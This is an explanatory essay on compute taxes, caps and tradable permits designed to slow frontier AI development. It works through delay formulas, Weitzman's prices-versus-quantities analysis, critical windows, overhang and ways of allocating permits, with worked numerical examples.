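# Tolls on Frontier AI Development: What They Would Require and Who Would Sign On

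## What a toll on frontier AI development is

A toll on frontier AI development is a charge, in money or forfeited computing power, that rises with the effort a company puts into training and improving its most capable AI models. It is meant to slow that work. Frontier developers are companies that train models at or near the highest capability reached so far. The best-resourced are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Their main physical input is compute, the computing power used to train, test and run AI models. Engineers measure it in chip-hours or arithmetic operations (FLOP). Most designs that would work as tolls base the charge on compute.

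No standard proposal is called a "toll". Schemes that would work as one go by other names, such as compute taxes, caps, quotas, tradable permits, and pledges to hold back a share of computing power. Their goal has a somewhat more common name, "pacing". *How to pace the US frontier*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, uses that word to mean delaying the arrival of AI above a given level of capability, either in one country or internationally. Employees of AI companies urged international pacing in a 2026 statement.

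The definition of a toll should include its purpose because the same tax can serve different ends. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026), a paper about making AI more efficient, lists a tax on each company's FLOP use as a way to penalize waste. If developers learn to produce the same model with fewer operations, that tax has succeeded, but a toll in the same form has failed.

### The choices in every scheme

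Any toll needs a base, the quantity being charged for. It could be the final training run of each new model. It could be R&D compute, which is all the compute a developer uses to build better models, including for experiments, training runs and AI agents doing research. Or it could be all compute, including external inference, the running of finished models for outside customers. In *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, Faivre and Cen (2026) also consider several bases other than compute. They say a tax on tokens (the units of text that models sell) would mostly miss training. For the dangers of very large models, they lean towards a tax on excess profits, since any threshold of model size encourages firms to restructure around it. But they concede that a profits tax doesn't put a price on each additional unit of the dangerous activity. That is a serious defect in a toll, because a firm with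 no profits could train as much as it liked without paying.

The rate may be a percentage of the compute's cost or a fixed sum per unit, and it may stay flat or rise with the amount used. The firm that owes the toll need not be the one that hands it over. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, reports in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) that OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute from cloud companies. Cloud companies could therefore collect a toll from them, much as shops collect sales tax. Google and Meta mostly own their chips, so a tax on cloud purchases would miss them and push other firms to build their own data centres. To fix this, Faivre and Cen suggest a charge per unit on all data-centre use, including internal use.

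A government can spend the revenue from a toll on oversight, on people harmed by AI, or on anything else. Its choice hardly affects how much the toll delays AI development, unless the money goes back to developers. Subsidising their chips, for example, would partly undo the delay.

The last choice is whether joining is voluntary. The OECD defines a tax as a compulsory payment, so a voluntary toll would not count as one. It would more likely be an agreement among several developers not to use some of their chips for capability research. This would raise no government revenue, and each company would have a reason to wait for its rivals to go first.

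### Why compute is the usual thing to charge

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) names four properties that make compute easier to govern than the other inputs to AI. Outsiders can detect it, because large-scale training needs industrial buildings full of chips, with enough power and cooling to run them. Whoever holds a chip decides who runs programs on it, and two users cannot have the same chip-hour. Anyone with access to compute can count it. Very few firms supply it, since the Taiwanese company TSMC makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips and depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML builds. Data and algorithms are much harder to charge for, because anybody can copy them once they are public, and talent is hard to measure.

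Compute use is hard to measure. A satellite picture can show a data centre but not what its chips are doing, so most schemes depend on some auditing of compute use. There is also no agreed standard for measuring training compute, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article. Most estimates cover only the final pre-training run, the long first stage in which a model learns from a very large dataset, while the European Union's AI Act also counts fine-tuning and the making of synthetic data. What is counted would greatly affect how much revenue a toll raises and how much it delays development. The blogger felipecalerof estimates in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* that final training runs use only about 10% of R&D compute, so a toll on those runs alone would leave about 90% of that compute untolled.

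Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025 chipmakers had sold AI chips with the combined computing power of about 20 million Nvidia H100s, a standard unit of comparison. The world's stock tripled that year. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, and its compute had been growing roughly fourfold a year. Its president testified that it would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple its 2025 spending. The five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute, though Epoch AI stresses that its figures for individual developers are tentative.

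Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated on 5 November 2026, gives more recent numbers. The compute used in frontier training runs has grown fivefold a year since 2020. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year, and a dollar spent on chips buys 49% more performance each year. The largest known data centre, xAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the capacity of 1.5 million H100s, nearly as much as all of OpenAI had at the end of 2025.

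### The Pigouvian argument

The standard economic case for such a charge goes back to Arthur Pigou, who argued in 1920 that when an activity harms people who have no part in it, its price is too low and there is too much of it. A Pigouvian tax, set equal to the harm from one more unit, makes whoever causes the harm pay for it, so they cut back to the point where the last unit is worth its full cost.

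Applied to frontier AI, the argument is that developers collect the gains from a more capable model, while the risk of a catastrophe, such as a loss of control over AI systems or their use to build biological weapons, falls on everyone, including people not yet born. Faivre and Cen count this among the externalities of AI (costs or benefits to third parties that prices leave out). They add that the size of the risk is "inherently speculative". This is a problem for the argument because a Pigouvian rate has to equal the marginal harm, and nobody knows the marginal harm of another 10^26 operations.

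People can also dispute whether frontier development harms others on balance. Pigou's examples included benefits to others, such as new knowledge, which call for a subsidy. Someone who expects frontier models to speed up medicine a good deal, and who thinks catastrophe very unlikely, could accept all of Pigou's reasoning and conclude that governments should pay developers to go faster. The case for a toll therefore depends on a judgement about risk that can't be derived from the economics. Once a government has decided that slower is better, it can stop trying to price the harm, choose the delay it wants, and use economics to work out what charge would produce it.

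### Setting a price or setting a quantity

A government that wants less of something can put a price on it and let firms decide how much to use, or it can cap the quantity and let the market set the price. If the government has full knowledge, then for any cap there is a tax that leads to the same use. The economist Martin Weitzman, in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), analyzed what happens when the government misjudges costs.

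Suppose developers would use 100 units of research compute without a toll. The regulator believes that giving up the first unit would cost them $1, the second $2, and so on. It judges that the right cut is 40 units, the point at which giving up one more unit is worth $40 to the rest of society. If the regulator were right about the developers' costs, a charge of $40 a unit and a cap of 60 units would have the same effect on compute use. But each unit is actually worth $20 more to the developers than the regulator thought.

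Under the charge, they now give up only 20 units and go on using 80. Under the cap, they still give up 40, but the last unit costs them $60. Which policy does worse depends on how the benefit of restraint changes with the size of the cut. If every unit given up is worth $40 to society, the best cut is 20 units, which the charge achieves, and the cap wastes about $200. If instead the value of giving up one more unit is $40 when the cut is 40 units, and $4 higher for each unit the cut falls short of that, the best cut is 36 units. The cap then overshoots by 4 units, a loss of about $40, while the charge falls 16 short and loses about $640.

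Weitzman's general result has the same shape. The expected advantage of a price over a quantity is

Δ = σ²(B″ + C″) / 2C″²

where σ² is the variance of the regulator's error about marginal cost, C″ is the slope of marginal cost, and B″ is the slope of marginal benefit, which is negative. In the example σ² is 400 and C″ is 1. With flat benefits (B″ = 0) the price wins by 200; with steep ones (B″ = −4) it loses by 600. Prices do better when marginal benefits are flatter than marginal costs, and quantities do better when they are steeper. Uncertainty about the benefits drops out, so long as it is independent of the uncertainty about costs.

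For climate change, this rule favours taxes. Weitzman (2018) explains in *Prices or Quantities Dominate Banking and Borrowing* that a few years of emissions add so little to the carbon dioxide already in the air that the benefit of each tonne avoided is nearly constant. For frontier AI, felipecalerof argues that catastrophic risks may arrive abruptly at some level of capability, which favours a cap, while harms such as unemployment grow smoothly and suit a tax. That seems broadly right, but the case for a cap is weaker because nobody knows where the dangerous level lies, so the expected harm rises fairly gradually with capability.

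Two further points in Weitzman's analysis support using quantity limits rather than prices for AI. First, compute would plausibly become more valuable to developers just when it becomes more dangerous, such as when AI research suddenly speeds up. Developers facing a fixed price would then pay it and carry on when restraint mattered most. Second, prices have a greater advantage when many independent firms with different costs share the reduction, but the frontier consists of a handful of firms using much the same technology.

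A cap has drawbacks too. Sastry and colleagues consider a crude cap, a legal limit on the number of AI chips made each year. They expect it to raise the price of compute for everyone, discourage investment in chip factories and provoke opposition from powerful firms, without giving the government any say over who gets the chips. A regulator can also combine a price with a limit on quantity. Weitzman notes that the combination can do at least as well as either alone, because each is a special case of it.

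### How a charge becomes delay

The arithmetic of a tax on compute is short. Take a developer with a given budget for compute. A tax at rate t multiplies the price by 1 + t, so the same money buys less by a factor of 1 + t. If the compute that the developer can afford grows g-fold a year, it makes up the lost ground after d years, where g^d = 1 + t. Solving for d gives the delay:

d = ln(1 + t) / ln(g)

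With g = 3, the rate at which the world's stock of AI compute grew in 2025, a 10% tax delays development by about one month and a 100% tax by about seven and a half months. The delay from a 100% tax is always exactly one doubling time, because the tax halves what a dollar buys. The length of these delays depends on which growth rate one thinks is relevant.

| What is growing | Growth a year | Delay from a 10% tax | Delay from a 100% tax |
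|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power of chips sold each quarter | 2.5× | 1.2 months | 9.1 months |
| World stock of AI compute | 3× | 1.0 month | 7.6 months |
| OpenAI's compute | 4× | 0.8 months | 6.0 months |
| Compute in frontier training runs | 5× | 0.7 months | 5.2 months |

If OpenAI kept to its $50 billion budget for 2026, a 10% tax on all its compute would take about $4.5 billion of that and set the company back by less than a month. The same formula gives the tax rate needed for a chosen delay. At g = 3, a six-month delay would require a 73% tax, a one-year delay 200%, and a two-year delay 800%.

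A constant tax rate delays compute growth by a fixed amount of time but doesn't slow it. Under a 100% tax, compute still triples every year, but from half the level. To slow growth itself, the rate must keep rising. Cutting growth from threefold to twofold a year means raising one plus the tax rate by half each year, which gives a tax of 50% after one year, 125% after two, about 240% after three and about 660% after five. Three years' worth of growth in compute would then take about four and three-quarter years.

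A fixed sum per operation would do some of this by itself, because chips get cheaper. If performance per dollar keeps improving by 49% a year, a charge that starts at 10% of the price of compute and stays the same in dollars would be about 73% of the price five years later. In the long run, the charge would far exceed the price of the chips, and compute would grow only as fast as budgets do.

All of this assumes that the tax does not change the developer's budget, which may still grow for other reasons (that growth is part of g). This is a strong assumption for companies whose investors have been willing to triple their spending in a year. If investors cover the whole charge, there is no delay, and if the tax deters them, the delay is longer than the formula gives. The formula also assumes that the pre-tax price stays the same. Chip supply is slow to change, so in the short run a toll on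 every buyer might only force sellers to lower their prices, with as many chips running as before. A toll on frontier research alone avoids this problem, since the chips can go to other uses. A tax on chip sales does not affect chips already in place, so it would take a while to reach its full effect.

The formula also assumes that algorithms don't improve. It gives a delay in compute, but capability also depends on how well developers use that compute. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research which found that, every nine months, better algorithms had the same effect as doubling training compute. If that pace held regardless of the toll, the combined growth from compute and algorithms would be about 7.6-fold a year, and a 100% tax would delay a given capability by about four months instead of seven and a half. But developers also need compute to find better algorithms,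 both for experiments and increasingly for AI agents that do the research. A toll that reduced the number of experiments would slow algorithmic progress too, which is why felipecalerof would apply the charge to R&D compute. Even a long delay may partly reverse when the toll ends, because of overhang, the unused potential for faster progress that builds up in the meantime.

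## A rising tax on research compute with a cap above it

Probably the first toll on AI development with a worked-out formula was "data taxation". Two participants in an AI governance hackathon proposed it soon after OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023. They wanted a fee that would discourage ever larger general models but cost next to nothing for, say, a model that reads medical scans. A flat fee per byte of training data would not do this, since plenty of harmless research uses very large datasets. So they multiplied the amount of data by the size of the model:

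Φ = max(P × D × γ − E, 0)

P is the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside a model. D is the total data the model has been trained on so far, in bytes. γ is a price per parameter-byte, which varies by data type, such as text or images. E is an exempt amount, so that small projects owe nothing. The fee for a round of training is the value of Φ after that round minus its value before.

In an invented example, a developer trains a model with 400 billion parameters on 30 terabytes of text, the price is 10^-16 dollars and the exempt amount is $100 million. The product of the first three numbers is $1.2 billion, so the developer owes Φ = $1.1 billion. If it later trains the same model on another 10 terabytes, Φ rises to $1.5 billion and it owes the difference of $400 million. The developer saves nothing by splitting the training into stages, and the exemption applies only once.

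The proposal's example set the price so that the tax on a model with 175 billion parameters and 45 terabytes of text would be $1 billion, about 200 times what its training run was thought to cost. At the same price, the tax on a skin cancer detector with 800,000 parameters would be 73 cents.

The two participants also considered a fee that rises faster than model size. They worried, as one might about any steep tax, that the fee would collapse once developers could build equally dangerous models with fewer parameters. Suppose a regulator sets the fee at $1 trillion for the smallest model it thinks dangerous, and someone then builds an equivalent model with half the parameters. A proportional fee would fall to $500 billion, which still nobody could pay, but a steep enough fee could fall a millionfold, to $1 million.

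One commenter objected that a carbon tax is a poor comparison. A thousand motorists do about a thousand times the harm of one, so it makes sense to charge them all at the same rate. With AI, if the worry is catastrophe, the first company to reach a new level of capability does most of the harm, because it advances the frontier. A company that trains a similar model later adds much less harm, and a flat charge on it does not slow the frontier. The commenter suggested exempting any model below some fraction of the size of the largest existing one, perhaps 30%, and charging the others by how far they exceed that threshold. A company that trained a model twice as large as the previous largest would then pay on 1.7 times the previous largest size. Because the threshold would then double, a company that later matched the previous largest model would pay on only 0.4 times that size.

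The objection is right about flat charges, but followers should probably still pay something, because the leader is rushing partly because of them. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Gan (2026) models labs racing from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every domain. Each lab puts 11% of its compute into capability research when there are two labs, and 50% when there are three. These figures describe a scenario and are not estimates, but they suggest that a charge that reduced the number of competitors would also slow the leader.

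### Three restrictions on one developer

Parameters times data is a fair proxy for the compute in a training run, so the data tax was close to a toll on final training runs. In June 2026, felipecalerof published a design that covers all of a company's R&D compute instead. It sets a hard cap on the R&D compute a company may use in a year. Below the cap, a progressive tax starts at a threshold high enough to spare small firms and gets steeper as the company approaches the cap. The design also separately limits the number of operations in any single training run.

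The main reason for charging all R&D compute is that only about 10% of it goes to final training runs. That figure comes from an estimate for OpenAI in 2024, when the company spent around $5 billion on R&D compute, including about $500 million on the final runs of models it released. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, checked the pattern against MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese companies that disclosed their R&D compute spending when they went public. Final runs accounted for 22.6% of that spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. The sample is small and the error bars are wide, but final runs were a minority of the spending at all three companies.

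These are shares of spending, but the design measures compute in operations. Chips sit idle more during experiments than during a final run, while engineers wait, debug and restart failed jobs. If experiments got half as many operations per dollar, final runs with 10% of the spending would account for about 18% of the operations. A toll on final runs would still miss more than four-fifths of the operations.

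It may miss more now than in 2024. According to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, the value of the coding-agent work that OpenAI's researchers use was doubling roughly every month in autumn 2026. Agents that write and run experiments use R&D compute outside any final training run.

A toll on R&D compute also slows the search for better algorithms. A limit on the size of training runs slows it somewhat too, because some methods only work at scale. Training models to reason, for example, would have achieved little on a model as small as GPT-2. But ideas spread between companies through publications, rumours and the outputs of rivals' models. felipecalerof concedes that progress across the field might continue under company-level caps, in which case a field-wide cap would be needed as well. Company-level caps also constrain only the leading companies, so the companies behind them catch up.

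A cap has to be tight to cause much delay. In Gan's model, the speed of research rises with the square root of the compute it uses, while total compute doubles every six months. Halving the share of compute that goes to research delays the end of the race from 18 months to 22.1. This 4.1-month delay is shorter than the six months that the simple delay formula gives, because the delay takes time to build up. Delaying the end by a year requires cutting research's share of compute from 50% to 7.7%.

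The benefits of restricting experiments come slowly, and the limit on single runs stops a company from putting its whole allowance into one enormous run in the meantime. The limit also makes cheating harder. A company might pass off thousands of small experiments as serving customers, but it would struggle to disguise a training run that ties up a large part of its chips for months.

felipecalerof would count toward the annual total any compute or purchased AI service that a company controls and whose output benefits its R&D, including failed runs and synthetic data generation. Counting operations is harder to game than counting dollars or chip-hours. Regulators would have to combine the usage of related firms, because otherwise a developer could split in two and get two caps. They would also have to attribute compute to the user of the chips rather than the owner. Epoch AI's *Introducing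 the AI Chip Users explorer* notes that SpaceX, which now runs xAI's data centres, rents some of its capacity to Anthropic and Google. Distinguishing research from other uses is a problem for every scheme of this kind.

A developer could earn a higher cap with an approved safety case, a documented argument that it can manage the risks of faster progress. This would give developers a strong incentive to do safety research, since it could get them more research compute. But the officials who approve safety cases would have to decide what counts as safe enough. The design was supposed to avoid that question, because part of the case for a general slowdown is that nobody agrees on the answer. If the officials were lenient, the cap would rise to whatever level companies could argue for.

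In this design, the main response to unemployment is a separate tax on deploying the most capable models, since job losses depend on how widely firms use AI. This fits Faivre and Cen's view that each tax on AI should match a specific harm.

### Critical windows

The timing of the restrictions depends on what felipecalerof calls a critical window, the range of capabilities just short of seriously dangerous in which preparation does the most good. For alignment research, the window might open when models are advanced enough to show the problems researchers fear and help solve them. For unemployment, it might open when the first job losses make voters and politicians pay attention. The aim of a slowdown is then to spend as much useful time as possible inside the window, and delay at other times is much less valuable.

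A short pause can fail to lengthen the time the world spends in the window. Suppose, with invented numbers, that capability rises by one point a month and that the window runs from point 12 to point 24. Without any restriction, the world spends 12 months in it. If a regulator ordered a six-month pause at the start, and the pause only delayed everything by six months, the world would enter the window at month 18, leave at month 30, and still spend 12 months there.

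But chips and algorithms keep improving during the pause, and developers can use the improvements as soon as it ends. If progress then runs at 1.25 points a month for 16 months, it makes up four of the six lost months. The world enters the window after 15.6 months and leaves after 26, so it spends 10.4 months there instead of 12. If the window is further away, from point 24 to point 36, the catch-up ends before the world reaches it, and the pause doesn't change the time spent inside. Halving the speed of progress within the window, however, doubles the time there to 24 months.

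This was the problem with the six-month pause on giant training runs that the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, called for after GPT-4. If the window was still years away in 2023, a pause then would not have helped later.

Nobody can see where a window begins, and usefulness probably rises gradually as the danger gets closer. felipecalerof takes this as a reason for restrictions that officials can tighten or loosen as they learn more, but also accepts that a full pause could be right in some cases, such as when harm is very abrupt, when there is no good warning of it, or when preparation takes so long that slowing progress would not leave enough time.

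The argument also assumes that people use the time well. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models the case where safety research achieves nothing. Each month with a dangerous model in use then only adds exposure, so it is better to get past the dangerous levels quickly. A 12-month pause at the start lowers the probability of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points, because the developer waits at a fairly harmless level and later, with more compute, crosses the dangerous levels faster. A pause that starts after month 12.8 raises the risk, because the developer waits with a more dangerous model.

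So a burst of progress after a pause is bad if preparation works, but can be good if it doesn't. Gan's result depends on the assumption that making an advance quickly doesn't make it more dangerous. If hurried advances are riskier, catching up could add risk even when safety research is useless. Lingering also has drawbacks, such as giving thieves more time to steal a model or rivals more time to copy it.

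### Why overhang makes cheating more tempting

A regulator can avoid the burst of progress by not lifting the limit all at once. In Gan's scenario, a lab that has waited a year can follow its original schedule exactly with one-eighth of its compute on research, instead of the half it would have needed before. A limit of one-eighth would therefore preserve the whole year's delay, but it would be difficult to keep in place as the overhang grows.

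Overhang makes breaking the limit more tempting. As chips and algorithms improve, reaching the forbidden level gets cheaper, so more companies and countries can afford it. Breaking the limit also brings a bigger jump in capability than it would have at the start.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) quantifies this for two countries. A rival that begins six months behind needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped. After both sides pause for 24 months, during which compute doubles four times, the rival needs only 5.74 months to close the same capability gap. A rival that cheats at that point therefore has to stay hidden for less than half as long.

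A cap measured in operations also becomes less restrictive as hardware and software improve. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of computing capacity therefore supported nearly 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier. If that trend continued, a regulator who wanted the work of research agents to no more than double each year could raise the cap on their compute by only about 13% a year.

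The overhang may be smaller than this suggests. A slowdown allows some progress, so less overhang builds up than during a pause. If the slowdown lasted for years, lower demand for chips would also slow hardware improvement, which depends a good deal on manufacturers' experience and scale. Compute is scarce at the moment, so chips freed from one use may go straight to another. Progress may also eventually reach physical limits, and a regulator could then remove the restrictions without causing a burst of progress. felipecalerof is unsure how these effects add up, and it is hard to see how anyone could be confident at present.

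### Does the tax add anything to the cap?

The design's pairing of a cap for sudden dangers with a tax for gradual harms is less secure than it looks. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) studies a firm scaling up a technology that may turn out to be good or bad for society. The firm and the regulator both learn about the technology as it grows and as time passes, and nobody can undo the growth. The regulator does not know what else the firm has learned or how little the firm cares about harm to others. The regulator chooses the policy whose worst possible outcome is least bad.

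That policy is an "adaptive speed limit", a maximum scale for each date that changes as evidence comes in. Harm rises smoothly with scale in this model, but a cap is still best because the regulator doesn't know enough about the firm. The shape of the harm doesn't affect this result. The speed limit is also the only one of the equally robust policies that a regulator would never have reason to abandon partway through.

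The result also counts against a tax below the cap. The best policy must let the firm go up to the cap without a penalty, since a tax could hold back a technology that the regulator would want to scale up. A firm that privately has bad news may choose to stop below the cap.

But Koh and Sanguanmoo model only one firm. As felipecalerof points out, when there are several, a tax can leave research compute with the firms that get the most value from it, which equal caps can't do. But felipecalerof also notes that the firms willing to pay most may be those closest to automating AI research, and if so the tax steers compute towards the most dangerous use. That seems likely enough that the tax shouldn't be the main safeguard against catastrophic risk. It is probably best used to slow firms down before they reach the cap, and to raise money.

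A tax also weakens as firms become willing to pay more. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. A charge of $500 million a year would have more than doubled the company's compute costs in 2023, but would add only a little over 1% at the third-quarter 2026 rate. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) examined Anthropic's building plans and concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to further growth.

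Labs in a race could have enough at stake to justify paying a very large toll. In Gan's three-lab scenario, finishing a month earlier raises the value of a lab's stake by 2.75%, before allowing for the risk of catastrophe. To slow the labs to the pace they would choose together, a toll would have to take about 2.7% of the stake for each month gained. If the stake were worth $1 trillion, a figure used only for illustration, the toll would be about $27 billion for each month gained.

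Letting firms pay more tax to go faster has some merit, because it uses up some of the overhang and so reduces the reward for cheating. The risk is that firms will speed up just when restraint matters most.

### An example with three bands

Suppose that all chips are H100s and that a chip-hour costs $2, which is within the range Denain and Wu assume. For simplicity, the regulator counts chips in continuous use rather than operations. All the other figures are invented. A larger developer has $17.5 billion a year for research compute, enough to run 1 million chips without a tax. A smaller one has $5.3 billion, enough for 300,000.

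In the first year, each developer's first 200,000 chips are free of tax. The next 400,000 are taxed at 50%, and any beyond that at 200%. The hard cap is 1.2 million chips. A chip-hour costs $2 before tax, so an extra one costs $3 in the middle band and $6 in the top one.

With $17.5 billion, the larger developer can now run 667,000 chips, a third fewer than before. It ends up in the top band, where another chip-hour costs $6. The smaller developer can run 267,000 chips, 11% fewer than before, and pays $3 for another chip-hour. If research compute would otherwise triple every year, the tax sets the larger developer back by about four and a half months and the smaller one by just over a month. This partly answers the first-mover objection, because the charge falls mainly on whoever is ahead.

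The limit on single runs matters even at this reduced scale. The larger developer could complete a training run of about 1.5 × 10^27 operations by running its 667,000 chips at 30% of their top speed for three months. Final runs usually use a tenth of a developer's yearly research compute, which in this case would be about 6 × 10^26 operations. A limit of 10^27 would allow a final run of that size but rule out the three-month run.

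Suppose next that both budgets triple each year and that the regulator wants the larger developer's research compute to no more than double each year. The regulator can double the thresholds each year and raise the tax rates as well. Leaving the schedule unchanged would be too strict, because the developer would reach the cap in the second year and its research compute could not grow after that. If the regulator tripled all the thresholds each year instead, research compute would triple too.

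| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tax ($2 an hour) up to | 200,000 chips | 400,000 | 800,000 |
| Middle band up to | 600,000 chips | 1.2 million | 2.4 million |
| Tax in the middle band | 50% | 125% | 237.5% |
| Price of a chip-hour there | $3.00 | $4.50 | $6.75 |
| Tax in the top band | 200% | 500% | 950% |
| Price of a chip-hour there | $6.00 | $12.00 | $21.00 |
| Hard cap | 1.2 million chips | 2.4 million | 4.8 million |
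| Larger developer runs | 667,000 chips | 1.33 million | 2.67 million |
| Smaller developer runs | 267,000 chips | 622,000 | 1.36 million |

If the regulator doubled the thresholds but left the tax rates at 50% and 200%, the larger developer's research compute would grow 2.5-fold in the second year and 2.6-fold in the third. It would reach the cap in the fourth year. After that, the cap would limit growth to a doubling each year, and the tax would no longer affect the growth rate.

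Even with the rising rates, the smaller developer narrows the gap with the larger one, from 40% as many research chips in the first year to 51% in the third. Anyone who worries mainly about how far the frontier has moved can accept this, but those who think close competition makes companies reckless have reason to worry. They might prefer lower thresholds that apply to the smaller developer too.

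The faster a developer's budget grows, the faster the tax has to rise. Epoch AI finds that Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. One plus the average tax rate would have to double every year for a budget that grows fourfold, compared with rising by half for one that grows threefold.

By the third year of the schedule, the larger developer would be paying about $111 billion in tax and $47 billion for chips. Investors would probably refuse to keep tripling a budget if 70% of it went to the government, so a schedule with much lower rates might be enough to deter them. But a regulator can't know in advance what rate would do so. A cap of 2.67 million chips would limit the developer to the same amount of research compute without taking the $111 billion, so companies would presumably fight it less hard.

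Somebody has to revise the schedule every year, or more often if progress speeds up. felipecalerof doubts that a central body could decide quickly enough and offers two alternatives. The first is automatic triggers that would tighten the restrictions when, for instance, AI raises researchers' productivity by more than a set amount, or a company's internal research takes more than a set share of its compute. The second is a schedule of limits fixed years ahead, which applies unless officials override it. Companies could plan around a fixed schedule, but it relies on a forecast of AI progress. If it were designed for budgets that triple, it would soon be too weak if they quadrupled.

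## Tradable permits for computing power

A permit market caps total research compute but, unlike a separate cap for each developer, lets developers trade their shares. The regulator sets a total for the year and divides it into permits, each covering one chip for one hour or a fixed number of operations. It gives or sells the permits to developers, who can then trade them. At the end of the year, each developer must hand in enough permits to cover the use that auditors have verified, and pays a penalty for any shortfall.

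Whether the cap holds depends on the form of the penalty. If a company could settle a shortfall with a fine of $10 a chip-hour, nobody would pay more than $10 for a permit, and any company that valued compute above that would exceed the cap and pay the fine, which would turn the scheme into a tax. The European Union's carbon market avoids this. According to Homaio, a carbon investment company, a firm that falls short must still buy the missing permits in addition to paying a fine of €100 a tonne, which has risen with inflation since 2012.

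Suppose two developers want chips for research (the numbers here are invented). The leader's first chip-hour is worth $8 more than it costs to run, and the surplus from an additional chip-hour falls by $1 for every 100,000 chips the leader adds. The follower's surplus starts at $5 and falls at the same rate. Without a cap, the leader runs 800,000 chips and the follower 500,000. The regulator caps the total at 900,000 and gives each developer permits for 450,000.

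At that point, an extra chip-hour is worth $3.50 to the leader and only 50 cents to the follower, so both gain from a sale at any price in between. They stop trading when an extra chip-hour is worth $2 to each of them. By then the follower has sold permits for 150,000 chips, leaving the leader with 600,000 chips and the follower with 300,000. The total is still 900,000, and if all the permits sold for $2 per chip-hour, each developer is nearly $1 billion a year better off than it would be without the trade.

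But the trade also speeds up the leader. Suppose that research compute would otherwise triple every year and that the cap rises at the same rate. The leader would be 6.3 months behind its unrestricted path with 450,000 chips, but only 3.1 months behind with 600,000. Trading therefore halves the delay at the frontier, even though the total number of chips stays the same.

The market would also be very small. Thousands of European plants trade carbon permits, but only a handful of companies train frontier models. A company that was behind might refuse to sell permits because the extra computing power would help its rival pull ahead, or the leader might buy permits it didn't need just to keep them from other companies.

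### Free permits or an auction

In this example, the starting allocation of permits affects who pays but not who ends up using the chips. If the regulator gave all the permits to the leader, the leader would sell a third of them to the follower.

Under "grandfathering", each company receives free permits for a fixed fraction of its past use. Here the fraction would be 69%, so the leader would get permits for about 554,000 chips and the follower for 346,000. In an auction, both would pay $2 per chip-hour for every permit. The table shows each developer's yearly gain from its research chips, after paying for the chips and any permits.

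| | Leader | Follower | Government revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | $28.0 billion | $11.0 billion | 0 |
| Free permits by past use | $25.5 billion | $10.0 billion | 0 |
| Free permits, equal shares | $23.7 billion | $11.8 billion | 0 |
| Auction | $15.8 billion | $3.9 billion | $15.8 billion |

Giving out free permits based on past use, auctioning them, and dividing them equally all lead to the same use of compute and the same delay. Each developer loses about 9% of its gain under free permits based on past use, while under an auction the leader loses 44% and the follower 64%. Under equal shares, the follower is better off than with no cap, so it might lobby for a cap.

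Grandfathering would therefore do the most to win over the incumbents as a group. It would give them valuable permits, which newcomers would have to buy from them. An auction would offer incumbents nothing in return for their support, though newcomers could bid on the same terms as everyone else.

Sharing out permits by past use is awkward in an industry that grows this fast. If companies expect a future year to determine their share, they have a reason to run more chips that year, which speeds up the work the scheme is meant to slow. Using a past year avoids this but rewards companies that were large then. A 2023 baseline would badly hurt Anthropic, whose compute spending has grown enormously since.

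AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* includes a permit auction in "Plan A", its recommended scenario, in which the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence. According to *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026), countries would cap their production of robots and compute, sell permits to the highest bidders and pay the revenue to citizens as a dividend. Companies would have to buy permits before building the machines, which makes evasion harder than under a tax on existing ones.

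*Plan A by AI 2040*, a review on the forum LessWrong, puts the cap at fourfold growth a year. Sales of AI computing power currently grow more slowly than that, so the cap would not slow anything today. It is meant for an economy in which robots are multiplying quickly, and the plan relies on other measures to slow AI research. The reviewer expects sharing out the caps among countries to be the hardest part of the deal to negotiate. It raises the same dispute over grandfathering as sharing out permits among companies. Equal limits per person would reduce China's lead over the United States, while the United States would object to limits based on what each country already had.

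### Permits for high-stakes training runs

In February 2026, the World Economic Forum published *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, by Joel Christoph, an economist at the Harvard Kennedy School. Christoph suggests that a regulator identify "high-stakes" training runs by their compute and by signs of what the models can do. The regulator would cap the total compute for those runs in each period, and developers would need permits to carry them out. Independent evaluators would assess each developer, and developers with stronger safeguards and a lower risk of misuse would need fewer permits per unit of compute.

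Christoph would enforce this with random audits and escalating penalties, so that complying is cheaper than cheating. If permits cost $2 a chip-hour and auditors caught one violation in five, the penalty would have to exceed $10 a chip-hour to make cheating unprofitable on average.

The risk weights give developers a financial reason to invest in safety, but they also loosen the cap. If the regulator issued permits for 10^28 operations and every developer earned a weight of one-half, developers could run a total of 2 × 10^28 operations. When compute is tripling every year, that shortens the delay from the cap by about seven and a half months. The regulator could issue fewer permits as the average weight fell, and developers would still gain from being safer than their rivals.

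The cap covers only large training runs, so it would miss most R&D compute. Christoph also warns that developers might split up their work to stay below the threshold.

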